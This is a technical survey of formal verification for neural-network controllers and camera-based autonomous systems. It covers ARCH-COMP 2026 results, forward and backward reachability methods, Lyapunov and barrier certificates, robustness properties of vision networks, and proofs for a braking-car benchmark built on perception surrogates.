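ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools for verifying computer-controlled physical systems. In 2026, its category for neural network controllers had four tools and 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines CROWN bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models.

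The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller updates its command continuously instead of once per period. It therefore analyses a slightly different system, which changes the verdict on the single-pendulum benchmark.

The controllers are much smaller than the networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation. None has more than a thousand units, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The table gives results on nine of the benchmarks for the three tools that hold the command fixed between readings. The navigation benchmark has two rows because it has two controllers. "Violated" means the tool found a run that breaks the specification, and a dash means the report lists no result.

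| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Cart with rotating weight (TORA), ReLU controller | 4 | 20 s | proved, 9.0 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 66 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | proved, 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | undecided | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
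| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | violated, 6.8 s | violated, 6.1 s | violated, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | undecided |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | undecided | – | undecided |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | undecided | – |

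Cruise control is the benchmark most similar to the braking car. A car follows another at about 30 m/s, the leading car suddenly slows down, and the follower has to keep a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. The network has five layers of 20 units and issues a command every 0.1 seconds. All four tools proved the property in under four seconds.

The proof covers only a small set of starting states. The follower's starting speed ranges from 30 to 30.2 m/s, whereas the braking benchmark allows any speed from 0 to 30 m/s. Covering a full range of speeds would take many such runs, or better bounds. The braking network has two inputs and 700 ReLU units, which is within the range of sizes in the competition.

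The quadrotor shows how much the choice of sets matters. The drone's starting position and velocity are uncertain by 0.4 in each of six dimensions, and the drone has to reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could not decide the original problem, but it proved the property for a starting set 100 times narrower in each dimension, or a trillionth of the original volume.

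A short control period makes the problem harder because the errors build up over more steps. The cart-pole controller, which has to balance a pole on a moving cart, acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 steps. CORA proved the property only for a smaller starting set, with each side reduced to 40% of its original length and the volume to about 2.6%.

No tool solved the docking problem. A spacecraft approaching another has to keep its speed below a limit that depends on the distance between them:

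speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance

Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. The starting set probably contributes too. At its worst corner, the spacecraft already moves at 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an enclosure that is loose by 0.01 m/s in the first steps can't prove the property. JuliaReach proved it after halving the range of starting velocities, which raises the smallest initial margin to about 0.2 m/s.

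The previous year's competition used the same 12 benchmarks and had a fifth tool, NNV (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The verdicts of the other four tools hardly changed the following year. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

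The organisers included the navigation task to compare training methods. A robot has to drive around an obstacle and reach a goal area after six seconds. The two controllers have the same design, with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units each. Engineers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states, and the other with set-based training, which passes a set of nearby states through the network and adjusts the weights using the resulting set of outputs.

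CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard controller, but only 2.3 seconds for the robust one. This is probably because set-based training penalises outputs that change sharply when the input changes slightly, so the reachable sets spread more slowly.

The gain depends on the tool. CORA's time fell by a factor of about 180, and CROWN-Reach's by a factor of six. CORA's developers also work on set-based training with zonotopes, so the trained controller may suit their verifier particularly well. But JuliaReach, which had given no answer before, produced a proof in under eight seconds, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to one tool. The competition tests only whether each controller meets the specification, so its results don't show whether robust training made the robot slower or less efficient.

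### When the verdict depends on the pilot

VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units. In the benchmark, the aircraft is descending towards an intruder about 130 feet below it, and the two will meet horizontally in 25 seconds. The specification requires them to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps.

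After an advisory such as "do not descend", the pilot can choose among several accelerations. The full specification covers every choice, but most tools can't handle that efficiently, so the organisers also allow two fixed strategies. In one, the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. In the other, the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

| Initial rate of descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
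|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved safe | proved safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved safe | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight verdicts, and JuliaReach agrees on the four for the middle acceleration. At 22.5 ft/s, whether the same networks are safe depends on how the pilot follows the advice. Even the proof for 19.5 ft/s covers only the two strategies, not a pilot who switches between accelerations from one second to the next.

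A violation here is less serious than a collision. The ten steps end 15 seconds before the aircraft meet, so a violation means they came within 100 feet vertically while still well apart horizontally.

### Combining directions, and combining network and plant

The ARCH-COMP tools all propagate sets through the network and the plant in turn. Other verifiers encode both as one mixed-integer problem, which keeps more of the dependence between them but takes longer to solve. Two papers from 2026 try to make this second approach faster.

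*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis to prove that a system avoids the unsafe set. FABRIC computes forward from the starting states for most of the time steps and backward from the unsafe set for the rest. The proof requires that the two resulting sets not overlap at the step where the analyses meet.

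To prove that the system reaches its goal, FABRIC must compute a backward set that contains only states certain to reach the goal, so it has to underestimate the set instead of overestimating it. The forward set must then fit entirely inside the backward set.

For the largest of three unicycle controllers, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to check both the goal and the unsafe set in a single run. FABRIC took 385 seconds for the goal and 409 for the unsafe set, which made it 3.7 times as fast overall. On the easier cart problem, FABRIC took about eight times as long as forward analysis, though still under half a minute. On a six-variable model of an aircraft's orientation, it took up to twice as long for the two properties together. Backward analysis therefore saves time only on some problems, and the user still has to choose how to split the analysis between the two directions.

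Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, apply the branch and bound used in network verifiers to the whole loop. Their method lays out all the periods as one chain of alternating copies of the controller and the plant. It encloses each nonlinear term in the equations of motion between two linear functions, as CROWN does with a ReLU, and then passes linear bounds through the entire chain.

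If the bounds are too loose, the algorithm, called CLIPPER, can split the problem by fixing the sign of an undecided unit in the controller or by dividing the range of a state variable, which lets it enclose the plant's motion more tightly on each part. A graphics processor computes the linear bounds for many of the resulting cases at once. The bounds also retain how each later state depends on the first one, which addresses the main source of growth in the enclosures. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools.

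### Proofs without a time limit

The ARCH-COMP proofs each cover only a fixed period, between 0.4 and 40 seconds. That is long enough for a car braking to a halt, but a cruise controller may run for hours. Bak and Tran's backward search has no fixed time limit, but it proves safety only if the verifier eventually runs out of earlier states to check. Another kind of proof without a time limit uses a function, called a certificate, that assigns a number to every state, which avoids following the system step by step.

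Write F for one turn of the closed loop, so that x(k+1) = F(x(k)), with the network inside F. A Lyapunov function V shows that the system settles at a target state, here x = 0. It has to meet these conditions in a region around the target:

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x other than 0

V works like a measure of energy that falls with every step. The region must consist of all the states where V(x) is at or below some constant, so that a falling V keeps the system inside it. For the one-variable system above, V(x) = x² works, because V(F(x)) − V(x) = 0.81 · x² − x² = −0.19 · x², which is negative everywhere except at the target. This inequality covers every future step, whereas the interval method stopped giving useful results within a few steps.

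A barrier certificate B shows that the system never becomes unsafe:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

B(F(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0

The system starts where the barrier certificate B is at most zero, and no step can take it out of that region. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the system never reaches one. Unlike a Lyapunov function, a barrier certificate doesn't show that the system converges to an equilibrium.

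The braking car has a simple barrier certificate. At a command of 0.9 the car slows at 7.39 m/s², so its stopping distance is v²/14.78. Let

B(d, v) = v²/14.78 − d

B is positive if the distance is zero and the car is still moving, as the second condition requires. B starts at or below zero if the car starts at least v²/14.78 from the obstacle, which is 27.1 m at 20 m/s. For continuous motion, the third condition is that B must not increase where it equals zero. If the car slows at a rate a, B changes at the rate v · (1 − a/7.39), so the condition holds whenever the command is at least 0.9.

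The whole loop is safe if the network's command is at least 0.9 on the curve d = v²/14.78. Because the controller holds each command for 50 ms, this condition must also hold in the states from which the car could reach the curve within one period. At 20 m/s, that adds a strip about 0.7 m wide. A network verifier can cover the strip with small boxes and check each one. So a proof about the network can carry over to the car, provided that the equations of motion determine where the property has to hold.

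For more complicated machines, no simple formula gives the certificate, so engineers often train a second network to act as V or B and then check it. The verifier combines the controller, the plant and V into one formula, V(F(x)) − V(x), and tries to prove that it is negative using bound propagation and branch and bound. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the engineers can add that state to the training data and try again. A failed check doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because a different function might still work.

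The check is hardest close to the target, where the difference approaches zero and even slightly loose bounds give the wrong sign. Engineers can exclude a small neighbourhood of the target and verify the ring-shaped region around it. The proof then shows only that the system reaches that neighbourhood.

Akinwande and colleagues write in the FABRIC paper that certificates are often hard to compute in practice. The published benchmarks are also small. The drone stability benchmark from VNN-COMP, on which α,β-CROWN solved every instance and PyRAT proved none, has only six state variables, while the quadrotor benchmark, for which CORA's proof covers five seconds of flight, has twelve. The technique is getting faster, though. Kaulen and colleagues report that an addition to α,β-CROWN in 2025 cut the total running time on Lyapunov problems by more than half.

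## Which properties of a vision model can be stated and proved?

The proofs about control loops assume that the controller receives the true distance and speed. In a camera-driven car, a vision network estimates the distance. Engineers would like to prove that the network detects every pedestrian, or that it always estimates distance correctly, but no verifier can check these properties because nobody knows how to write them as conditions on pixels.

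In ACAS Xu, the distance to the intruder is one of the network's inputs, so "the intruder is close" can be written as a simple inequality. A vision network's inputs are brightness values, and whether they show a pedestrian depends on thousands of them together. A formula that decided this correctly for every possible image would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and engineers train networks because they have no such formula.

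*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about lane markings, which nobody can realistically define by the colours of pixels. It is much easier to specify the desired output, which is an estimated distance to the centre of the lane that is within r metres of the true distance. But a verifier that has only the network and a set of images can't compare the estimate with the true distance, because the true distance is a fact about the road.

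Researchers therefore prove substitute properties. For most of these, they take one image with a known correct answer, define a set of changes that should not affect that answer, and prove that the network's output stays the same, or nearly the same, for every image those changes can produce.

### Small changes to every pixel

The most common substitute is local robustness to pixel changes of up to ε. Researchers summarise a network's results as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness.

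Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for Konstantin Kaulen's networks, two of which classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. The network trained for changes of up to 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 66%. It classifies another 11% of the images correctly, but α,β-CROWN found a change of that size that alters the answer. Certified accuracy is 35% for the network trained for 8/255. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it is 28% even at 1/255.

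### Why attention is hard to bound

Many current vision models are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and computes, for each patch, how strongly to draw on every other patch. This step is called attention. For each pair of patches, the network multiplies two vectors to get a score s. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values v:

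w_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

output = w_1 · v_1 + … + w_n · v_n

Attention weights are computed from the image, whereas the weights in a ReLU network are constants, so the verifier has to bound products in which both factors vary. Suppose there are two patches, both scores lie between −1 and 1, and both values are 1. The output is then always 1, because the attention weights add up to 1. A verifier that uses intervals bounds each weight separately between 0.12 and 0.88, and so gets a range of 0.24 to 1.76 for the output.

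Linear bounds reduce this looseness, but splitting works less well than for ReLU. A product or an exponential is still curved on each half, so splitting reduces the error but does not remove it.

The α,β-CROWN team created a VNN-COMP benchmark to encourage work on verifying vision transformers. Its two networks have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, with two and three layers, and they classify 59.8% and 62.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has about 86 million parameters, more than 1,000 times as many. The team replaced the usual normalisation step, which divides by a quantity computed from the current image, with one whose divisor is constant after training.

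Each of the 200 instances lets every pixel change by up to 1/255 and has a time limit of 100 seconds. The team removed images for which an intensive search found a counterexample or simple bounds gave a proof. α,β-CROWN left 209 main-track instances unsolved in 2026, and 64 of them were in the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and image-generator benchmarks. At most 145 of the transformer instances were therefore unsolved, so it solved at least 55 of the 200. The benchmark dates from 2023, and Kaulen and colleagues describe the same networks and the same ε in the 2025 competition, so this measure of scale has not grown.

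### Rotation, blur and camera motion

A limit on how much each pixel can change describes movement poorly. Suppose one row of an image shows a dark car (brightness 0) next to a bright road (brightness 1), and the car ends at pixel 10. If the car moves s pixels to the right, the brightness of pixel 11 becomes max(0, 1 − s). A shift of one pixel therefore changes it from 1 to 0, so the limit ε must be 1 to cover the shift, which allows every possible image. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) note in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that even a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel.

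The alternative is to treat the shift s as the input and compute the image from it. A geometric transformation does this in three steps:

1. For each pixel of the new image, it finds the point in the original image that moves there. For a rotation, this means rotating the pixel's coordinates back by the angle.
2. It estimates the brightness p at that point from the neighbouring pixels.
3. It adjusts contrast and brightness by computing ψ · p + φ, where ψ and φ are constants.

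The same approach works for blur if the verifier checks all mixtures of a sharp image and a blurred copy, because every pixel then depends linearly on one number, the proportion of the blurred copy.

One tool, Semantify-NN, builds the transformation into the network as extra layers, but Estornell and colleagues say that this often gives loose bounds. Another, DeepG, computes a lower and an upper line for each pixel as functions of the transformation's parameters. In the example, if s lies between 0 and 2, the brightness of pixel 11 lies between 0 and 1 − s/2. The lines for all the pixels depend on the same s, so the verifier takes into account that the pixels change together and has only one input to split.

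Earlier methods applied one transformation to the whole image. Estornell and colleagues give each object its own transformation and a mask that marks its pixels. With a single object, each pixel of the final image is

(1 − m) · background + m · object

where m is the value of the transformed mask at that pixel. One of their test systems, Acrobot, is an arm with two links. The image of the first link rotates by its joint angle θ1. The image of the second rotates by θ2 and also moves with the end of the first link, to the point (r · cos θ1, r · sin θ1), where r is the length of the first link in pixels. If θ1 lies between 45° and 50° and θ2 between 10° and 13°, the method produces linear bounds on every pixel, which existing tools can carry through the controller and the equations of motion.

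The other two test systems are a cart-pole and a pendulum. All three consist of flat shapes on a known background, for which the method gives sound bounds. A street is harder to describe this way, because a turning car shows a side that was not in the original image.

The MetaRoom benchmark uses more realistic images, computed from detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms. Its classifiers have up to 7.4 million parameters and recognise 20 kinds of object. For a given camera movement, the benchmark records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes, and these ranges define a box of possible images. The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm forwards or a rotation of 0.00025°. A car at 20 m/s travels 1 m in one 50 ms control period, which is 100,000 times as far as the 0.01 mm movement.

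### Patches and keypoints

A patch property lets part of the image take any values, as if someone had put a sticker there. A 5-by-5 patch has 784 possible positions on a 32-by-32 grey image. The verifier can check one box for each position, with 25 free pixels and the rest fixed.

Requiring a network to always ignore small patches of an image can be wrong, because a patch could contain a complete picture of a pedestrian, which the network would then ignore. In an image 32 pixels wide with a 56° field of view, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 30 m away is about 1.7 pixels tall.

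*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) uses pictures of real objects instead. Its network finds 23 keypoints on a parked aircraft, such as points on the wings, and a separate program computes the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes 64-by-64 colour images. For each keypoint it produces a heatmap, whose brightest pixel is the estimated location.

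Luo and Liu made altered copies of 200 photographs by adding pictures of people, vehicles and other things found at airports. For each photograph, the set to verify consists of all weighted averages of the original and between one and four altered copies. This set has at most four free parameters, whatever the number of pixels. But it includes images with half-transparent people, which a camera would not normally record, and it leaves out images in which the same person stands one step to the left.

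The property limits the errors of all the keypoints jointly. To see why this matters, suppose a network marks the top and bottom of the car ahead, and a program computes the distance from the height between the marks. If both marks move up by two pixels, the height and the distance stay the same. Separate limits on each mark also have to allow for the top moving up while the bottom moves down. To keep the height correct to within one pixel, they could allow only half a pixel of error in each mark. A joint limit restricts only the difference:

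−1 ≤ (error of top mark) − (error of bottom mark) ≤ 1

The verifier computes a zonotope that contains every heatmap the network could produce. A mixed-integer solver then searches the zonotope for heatmaps whose brightest pixels give a forbidden combination of errors. If none exist, the property holds. If the solver finds one, the result is "unknown", because the zonotope also contains heatmaps the network can't produce. The full problem has 94,208 yes-or-no variables, one for each pixel of the 23 heatmaps. Luo and Liu first remove the pixels that can never be the brightest. With four added objects, this leaves about 50 variables on average if the objects are beside the aircraft, and roughly 800 to 2,000 if they overlap it.

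The table shows the share of images for which the verifier proved the property. The position limits apply to three directions.

| Allowed error in rotation and position | One object beside the aircraft | One object over the aircraft | Four objects over the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 99.5% | 95.4% | 51.6% |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 99.0% | 93.3% | 46.8% |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 71.6% | 64.2% | 20.9% |
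| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 10.3% | 6.2% | 1.9% |

With one object beside the aircraft, an earlier method that checks each keypoint separately proved 47.5% of the cases at the loosest limit and none at the other three. The joint method is clearly better, but it works well only at loose limits. For comparison, an error of 4 m would use up most of the braking car's 4.8 m margin.

The percentages count only photographs on which the network was accurate enough before any change. At the strictest limit, 97 of the 200 qualified. With one object beside the aircraft, the verifier proved the property for 10 of those 97. Luo and Liu also tested 100 random images from each set and found no failure for 86 of the 97. For each of the 76 photographs that passed these tests but were not proved, either the verifier's bounds are too loose or the random tests missed a failure.

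Luo and Liu conclude from the lower figures for overlapping objects that the network concentrates on the aircraft and is more vulnerable there. But at the loosest limit, random testing found no failures even with four objects over the aircraft, so looser bounds may explain much of the drop. The proofs apply to the keypoints, and a linear approximation links keypoint errors to position and rotation.

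The same study covers brightness shifts of up to 2 on the 0-to-255 scale and contrast changes of up to 1%. Both are very small compared with the change in light when a vehicle drives from sunlight into shade. The verifier proved about the same share of these cases as it did for objects beside the aircraft.

### Detector boxes and segmentation masks

An object detector returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. This ratio involves products of coordinates, so a limit on it is not a linear condition. A verifier can bound the position of each edge instead. If each edge of a 10-by-10-pixel box moves by at most one pixel, the ratio stays at 64% or more, and it is lowest when all four edges move inwards by a full pixel.

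VNN-COMP includes a reduced version of the YOLOv2 object detector, with a much smaller network in place of its main part. It takes 52-by-52 colour images and returns 845 boxes. The property to prove is that, under any change to the pixels within a set bound, at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. The simplest way to prove this is to pick one box and show that it keeps the same label and enough confidence under every such change.

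As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the property doesn't limit where that box is. For braking, the location and size matter, because a program can estimate the distance as

distance = focal length · height of the car / height of the box

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall and 30 m away has a bounding box 50 pixels high. If the box is one pixel too short, the distance calculated from its height rises to 30.6 m. In a 52-pixel image with a focal length of 50 pixels, the box is only 2.5 pixels high, and the same error gives 50 m. The property also leaves out the software that removes duplicate boxes, because it applies to the network's raw output.

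A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road or vehicle. The simplest property is that each pixel keeps its label, and a verifier can report the share of pixels for which it proved this. As with keypoints, separate results can be too pessimistic, because 50 pixels that could each change label in some image may never all change in the same image and hide an obstacle.

NNV can use star sets to analyse segmentation networks. For larger networks and images, it offers a statistical method whose guarantees hold only with a stated probability. None of the 30 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition covers segmentation, so there is no common measure of how large a segmentation network the tools can handle.

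### What a proof about one image leaves open

All these proofs concern changes to chosen images, so they don't show how the network behaves in a new scene, where its accuracy can be much lower. The most accurate network in the competition's traffic-sign benchmark was trained on German signs. It recognises 96.5% of German signs but only 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese signs, even when the comparison is limited to sign types that also appear in the German set.

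A network can also be robust and wrong. A network that answers "road clear" for every image is perfectly robust, and a verifier could prove its robustness around every photograph of an empty road for any ε. Benchmarks partly avoid this problem by using images with known labels. Camera images on the road have no labels, so a proof around the current image would show only that the network's answer is robust, not that it is correct.

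Local proofs are still useful. When a verifier finds a counterexample, engineers can examine that image and add it to the training data. A proof can also extend a measurement to nearby images. Suppose the distance estimate for a labelled photograph is wrong by 0.4 m, and a verifier proves that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel moves the estimate by more than 0.3 m. The error is then at most 0.7 m for every image in the box that shows the same true distance.

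Mitra and colleagues describe another use, in a study of an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. During operation, checks based on local properties of the network filter out images on which it is likely to be wrong. These checks made the whole system safer, although no proof about the network covered every image.

The table groups the properties by what tools could do with them in 2026.

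| Status | Property | Scale or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Provable at useful scale | The label stays the same when a few pixels change | VGGNet-16, 138 million parameters |
| Provable at useful scale | The label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 | 66% of CIFAR-10 test images, after special training |
| Provable only on small models or for tiny changes | The label from a vision transformer stays the same | 76,000 parameters, ε = 1/255 |
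| Provable only on small models or for tiny changes | Keypoint errors stay within a joint limit despite added objects or changes in brightness | 657,000 parameters, brightness shifts up to 2/255 |
| Provable only on small models or for tiny changes | The output stays within bounds when the camera or an object moves | Movements of 0.01 mm in scanned rooms; larger ones only in simple drawings |
| Provable only on small models or for tiny changes | A detector still finds the object, or a mask keeps its labels | Reduced detector with 52-by-52 images; no shared benchmark for masks |
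| Measurable only by statistics | The share of pedestrians detected on a given type of road | Engineers can sample and label such images but can't describe them all |
| Measurable only by statistics | Accuracy in another country or season | Needs labelled images from there |
| Not formally statable today | The network detects every pedestrian in every scene | No definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels |
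| Not formally statable today | The network recognises lane markings wherever a driver could see them | No definition of "lane marking" or "could see" in terms of pixels |

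## Can the whole path from camera to brake be verified?

A property of the whole car is easier to state than a property of its vision network. "The car stops before it reaches the obstacle" refers only to distance and speed, so nobody has to define a car or a pedestrian in terms of pixels. This property can hold even if the vision network is wrong about some images.

The proof has to cover the camera images because the braking command depends on them. It requires specifying which images the camera might deliver at every distance, and nobody has a formula for that.

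Researchers therefore either model the images with a perception surrogate or leave them out of the proof by assuming a perception contract.

### Replacing the camera with geometry

A surrogate computes an image from the state and, usually, a few extra numbers called latents, which represent the rest of the scene. The verifier joins the surrogate, the vision network and the controller into one large network that takes the state and the latents and returns a command. For the greyscale braking car, this network has six inputs instead of more than a thousand, and it can be analysed with the reachability methods for controllers that receive the state as numbers.

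Engineers can derive the surrogate from the rules of perspective if the scene is simple enough. NNLander-VeriF, a tool for aircraft landing, does this for a runway and expresses the camera as a neural network, but a different scene needs a new camera model. P. Habeeb and colleagues separate the scene from the camera model by describing the scene as a collection of triangles. Their method divides space into regions from which the camera takes the same image, so the network that processes the image runs only once per region. However, the number of regions can be huge, and Mitra and colleagues report that the largest road scenes, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour.

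Estornell and colleagues extended their bounds on moving shapes to the whole control loop, for colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the images took between 4 and 26 seconds, depending on the task. The enclosures were useful for several steps and then loosened.

### Learning the camera from images

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a surrogate instead of writing one. Their system steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 m/s, using a camera on the wing. The state consists of the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A network estimates both from a grey image of only 8 by 16 pixels, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle:

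steering angle = −0.74 · (estimated p) − 0.44 · (estimated θ)

The surrogate is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator makes an image from the state and two latents, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from genuine ones, in this case 10,000 frames from the flight simulator X-Plane. Most verifiers could not handle the generator's design, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, to imitate it.

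They divided the states into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to bound the steering angle over all values of the latents, then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could enter next. The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small. Within 16 seconds, the set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region near the centre line and stops changing. The aircraft then stays in that region indefinitely, so this proof has no time limit.

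Cai and colleagues later obtained tighter results on the same task by treating two control periods as one problem. Their final region had 240 cells, compared with 661 for the earlier method.

Training the generator introduced problems that a formula would have avoided. The generator produced images with odd artefacts at the ends of the latents' range, so Katz and colleagues cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. Another version of the simpler network left out large parts of the dashed centre line because of mode collapse, in which a generator learns only some of the images. A proof using that version would have covered a runway with hardly any dashes, and the proof would not have revealed the fault.

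To detect such gaps, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image that the generator can produce. The generator's recall is the share of training images for which this distance is within a chosen limit. Recall measures how well the generator covers its training images, which all came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

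### Whether a surrogate should have latents

A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that verifiers must therefore allow wide ranges for them, which produce many images that no camera would. They instead use a deterministic world model, a network that generates exactly one image for each state.

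This makes proofs much tighter. In a braking task with 96-by-96 images, the range the verifier computed for the safety margin averaged 0.48 m wide with the deterministic model and 1.83 m with a GAN. When the strength of the brakes was also uncertain, the best method still left 56% of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. That set covered only distances from 6 to 8 m and speeds from 6 to 6.4 m/s.

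But a real camera can produce many images of the same state, because the same car at the same distance looks different at noon and at dusk. A proof with a deterministic surrogate leaves out this variation. Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables but tie them to physical quantities. Their colour surrogate for the braking benchmark has a single latent variable, the height of the sun above the horizon, which ranges from 0° to 90°.

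Their model builds the picture from the state and then adjusts it according to the latent z. If h is a value in one of the network's last layers, the adjustment is

h(new) = (1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z)

where γ and β are linear functions of z. The model applies this once to the last layer of features and once to the image itself. Every value in a channel gets the same γ and β, so the latent mainly affects brightness and colour, while the state determines where things are. The verifier has to bound a product of two varying quantities, as it does with attention, but only in these two places. The whole model has 28,591 parameters, whereas the GAN for the same colour images has 3.86 million.

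When the latent variable is a physical quantity, such as the sun's height, an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. The proof lets this variable change freely at every step, so it must cover even a sun that moves from the horizon to overhead within 50 ms. This makes the proof harder than necessary, but any property proved this way also holds for realistic changes.

### The braking benchmark, cell by cell

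The braking benchmark divides the starting states into a grid of 100 × 100 cells, each covering 0.6 m of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed. A cell counts as proved only if the car stops in time from every state in it, for every 32-by-32 image that the surrogate can produce along the way.

In the greyscale version, Cai and colleagues found failures in 3,463 cells by simulation and proved 2,669 safe. The other 3,868, or about 39%, remained undecided, mostly because of rounding. For example, a car 60 m from the obstacle and moving at up to 0.3 m/s travels at most 1.5 cm in one period. The method then rounds the result outwards to whole cells, so the enclosure extends into the next cell, where the car could be up to 0.6 m closer and still moving at up to 0.3 m/s. After a hundred such steps, the enclosure reaches the obstacle.

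The method proved no cell safe when it rounded after every period. Cai and colleagues improved on this by combining three periods before each rounding, but combining more made the network too large to analyse in practice. Slowing the loop from 20 to 5 Hz reduced the undecided share to 3.5%, because the car's state changes more between roundings. The slower controller performed slightly worse, with 4.4% more unsafe cells.

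Akinwande and colleagues apply several methods to each cell, starting with those that need the least computation. They first simulate 5,000 random starting points and latents to look for a crash. If they find none, they compute reachable sets forward in time and split the cell into smaller pieces where the sets are too loose. For the pieces that remain, they analyse several periods as one problem, and finally they work backward from the collision states.

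| Surrogate and method | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN, 2026 procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, 2026 procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The 2026 procedure decided every greyscale cell. Of the 3,868 cells that the earlier method had left undecided, all but one were safe, so the earlier gap came from the verifier rather than the car. Backward analysis supplied 3,774 of the 6,536 proofs. Analysing several periods as one problem, the main improvement in the earlier method, decided only three cells, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why it helped so little. The cells that the earlier method had left undecided took about 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours.

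On colour images, the procedure decided just over 80% of the cells. Akinwande and colleagues had not yet run it on 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. They estimate that the full grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the last cells take as long as they did in greyscale.

The colour result also depends on two substitutions. The GAN released with the benchmark produced a problem too large for the memory of their graphics processor, so they used their own world model. They also replaced the released vision network, which uses attention, with a convolutional one, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. To measure what attention costs, they gave three vision networks a budget of 10 GPU-hours each, starting with the same block of 100 cells:

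| Vision network | Parameters | Average distance error | Cells proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.384 m | 120 |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 0.383 m | 55 |
| Attention, released size | 1.73 million | 0.166 m | 10 |

A network with attention yielded fewer than half as many proofs as one of about the same size and accuracy without it. The largest network was more than twice as accurate as the others but yielded a twelfth as many proofs as the convolutional one. Choosing the network that is easiest to verify may therefore make the car worse at judging distance. Verification can still work with attention, since Cai and colleagues had decided about 92% of the cells for an attention-based version, but with the loop slowed to 10 Hz.

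### Why a third of the cells are unsafe

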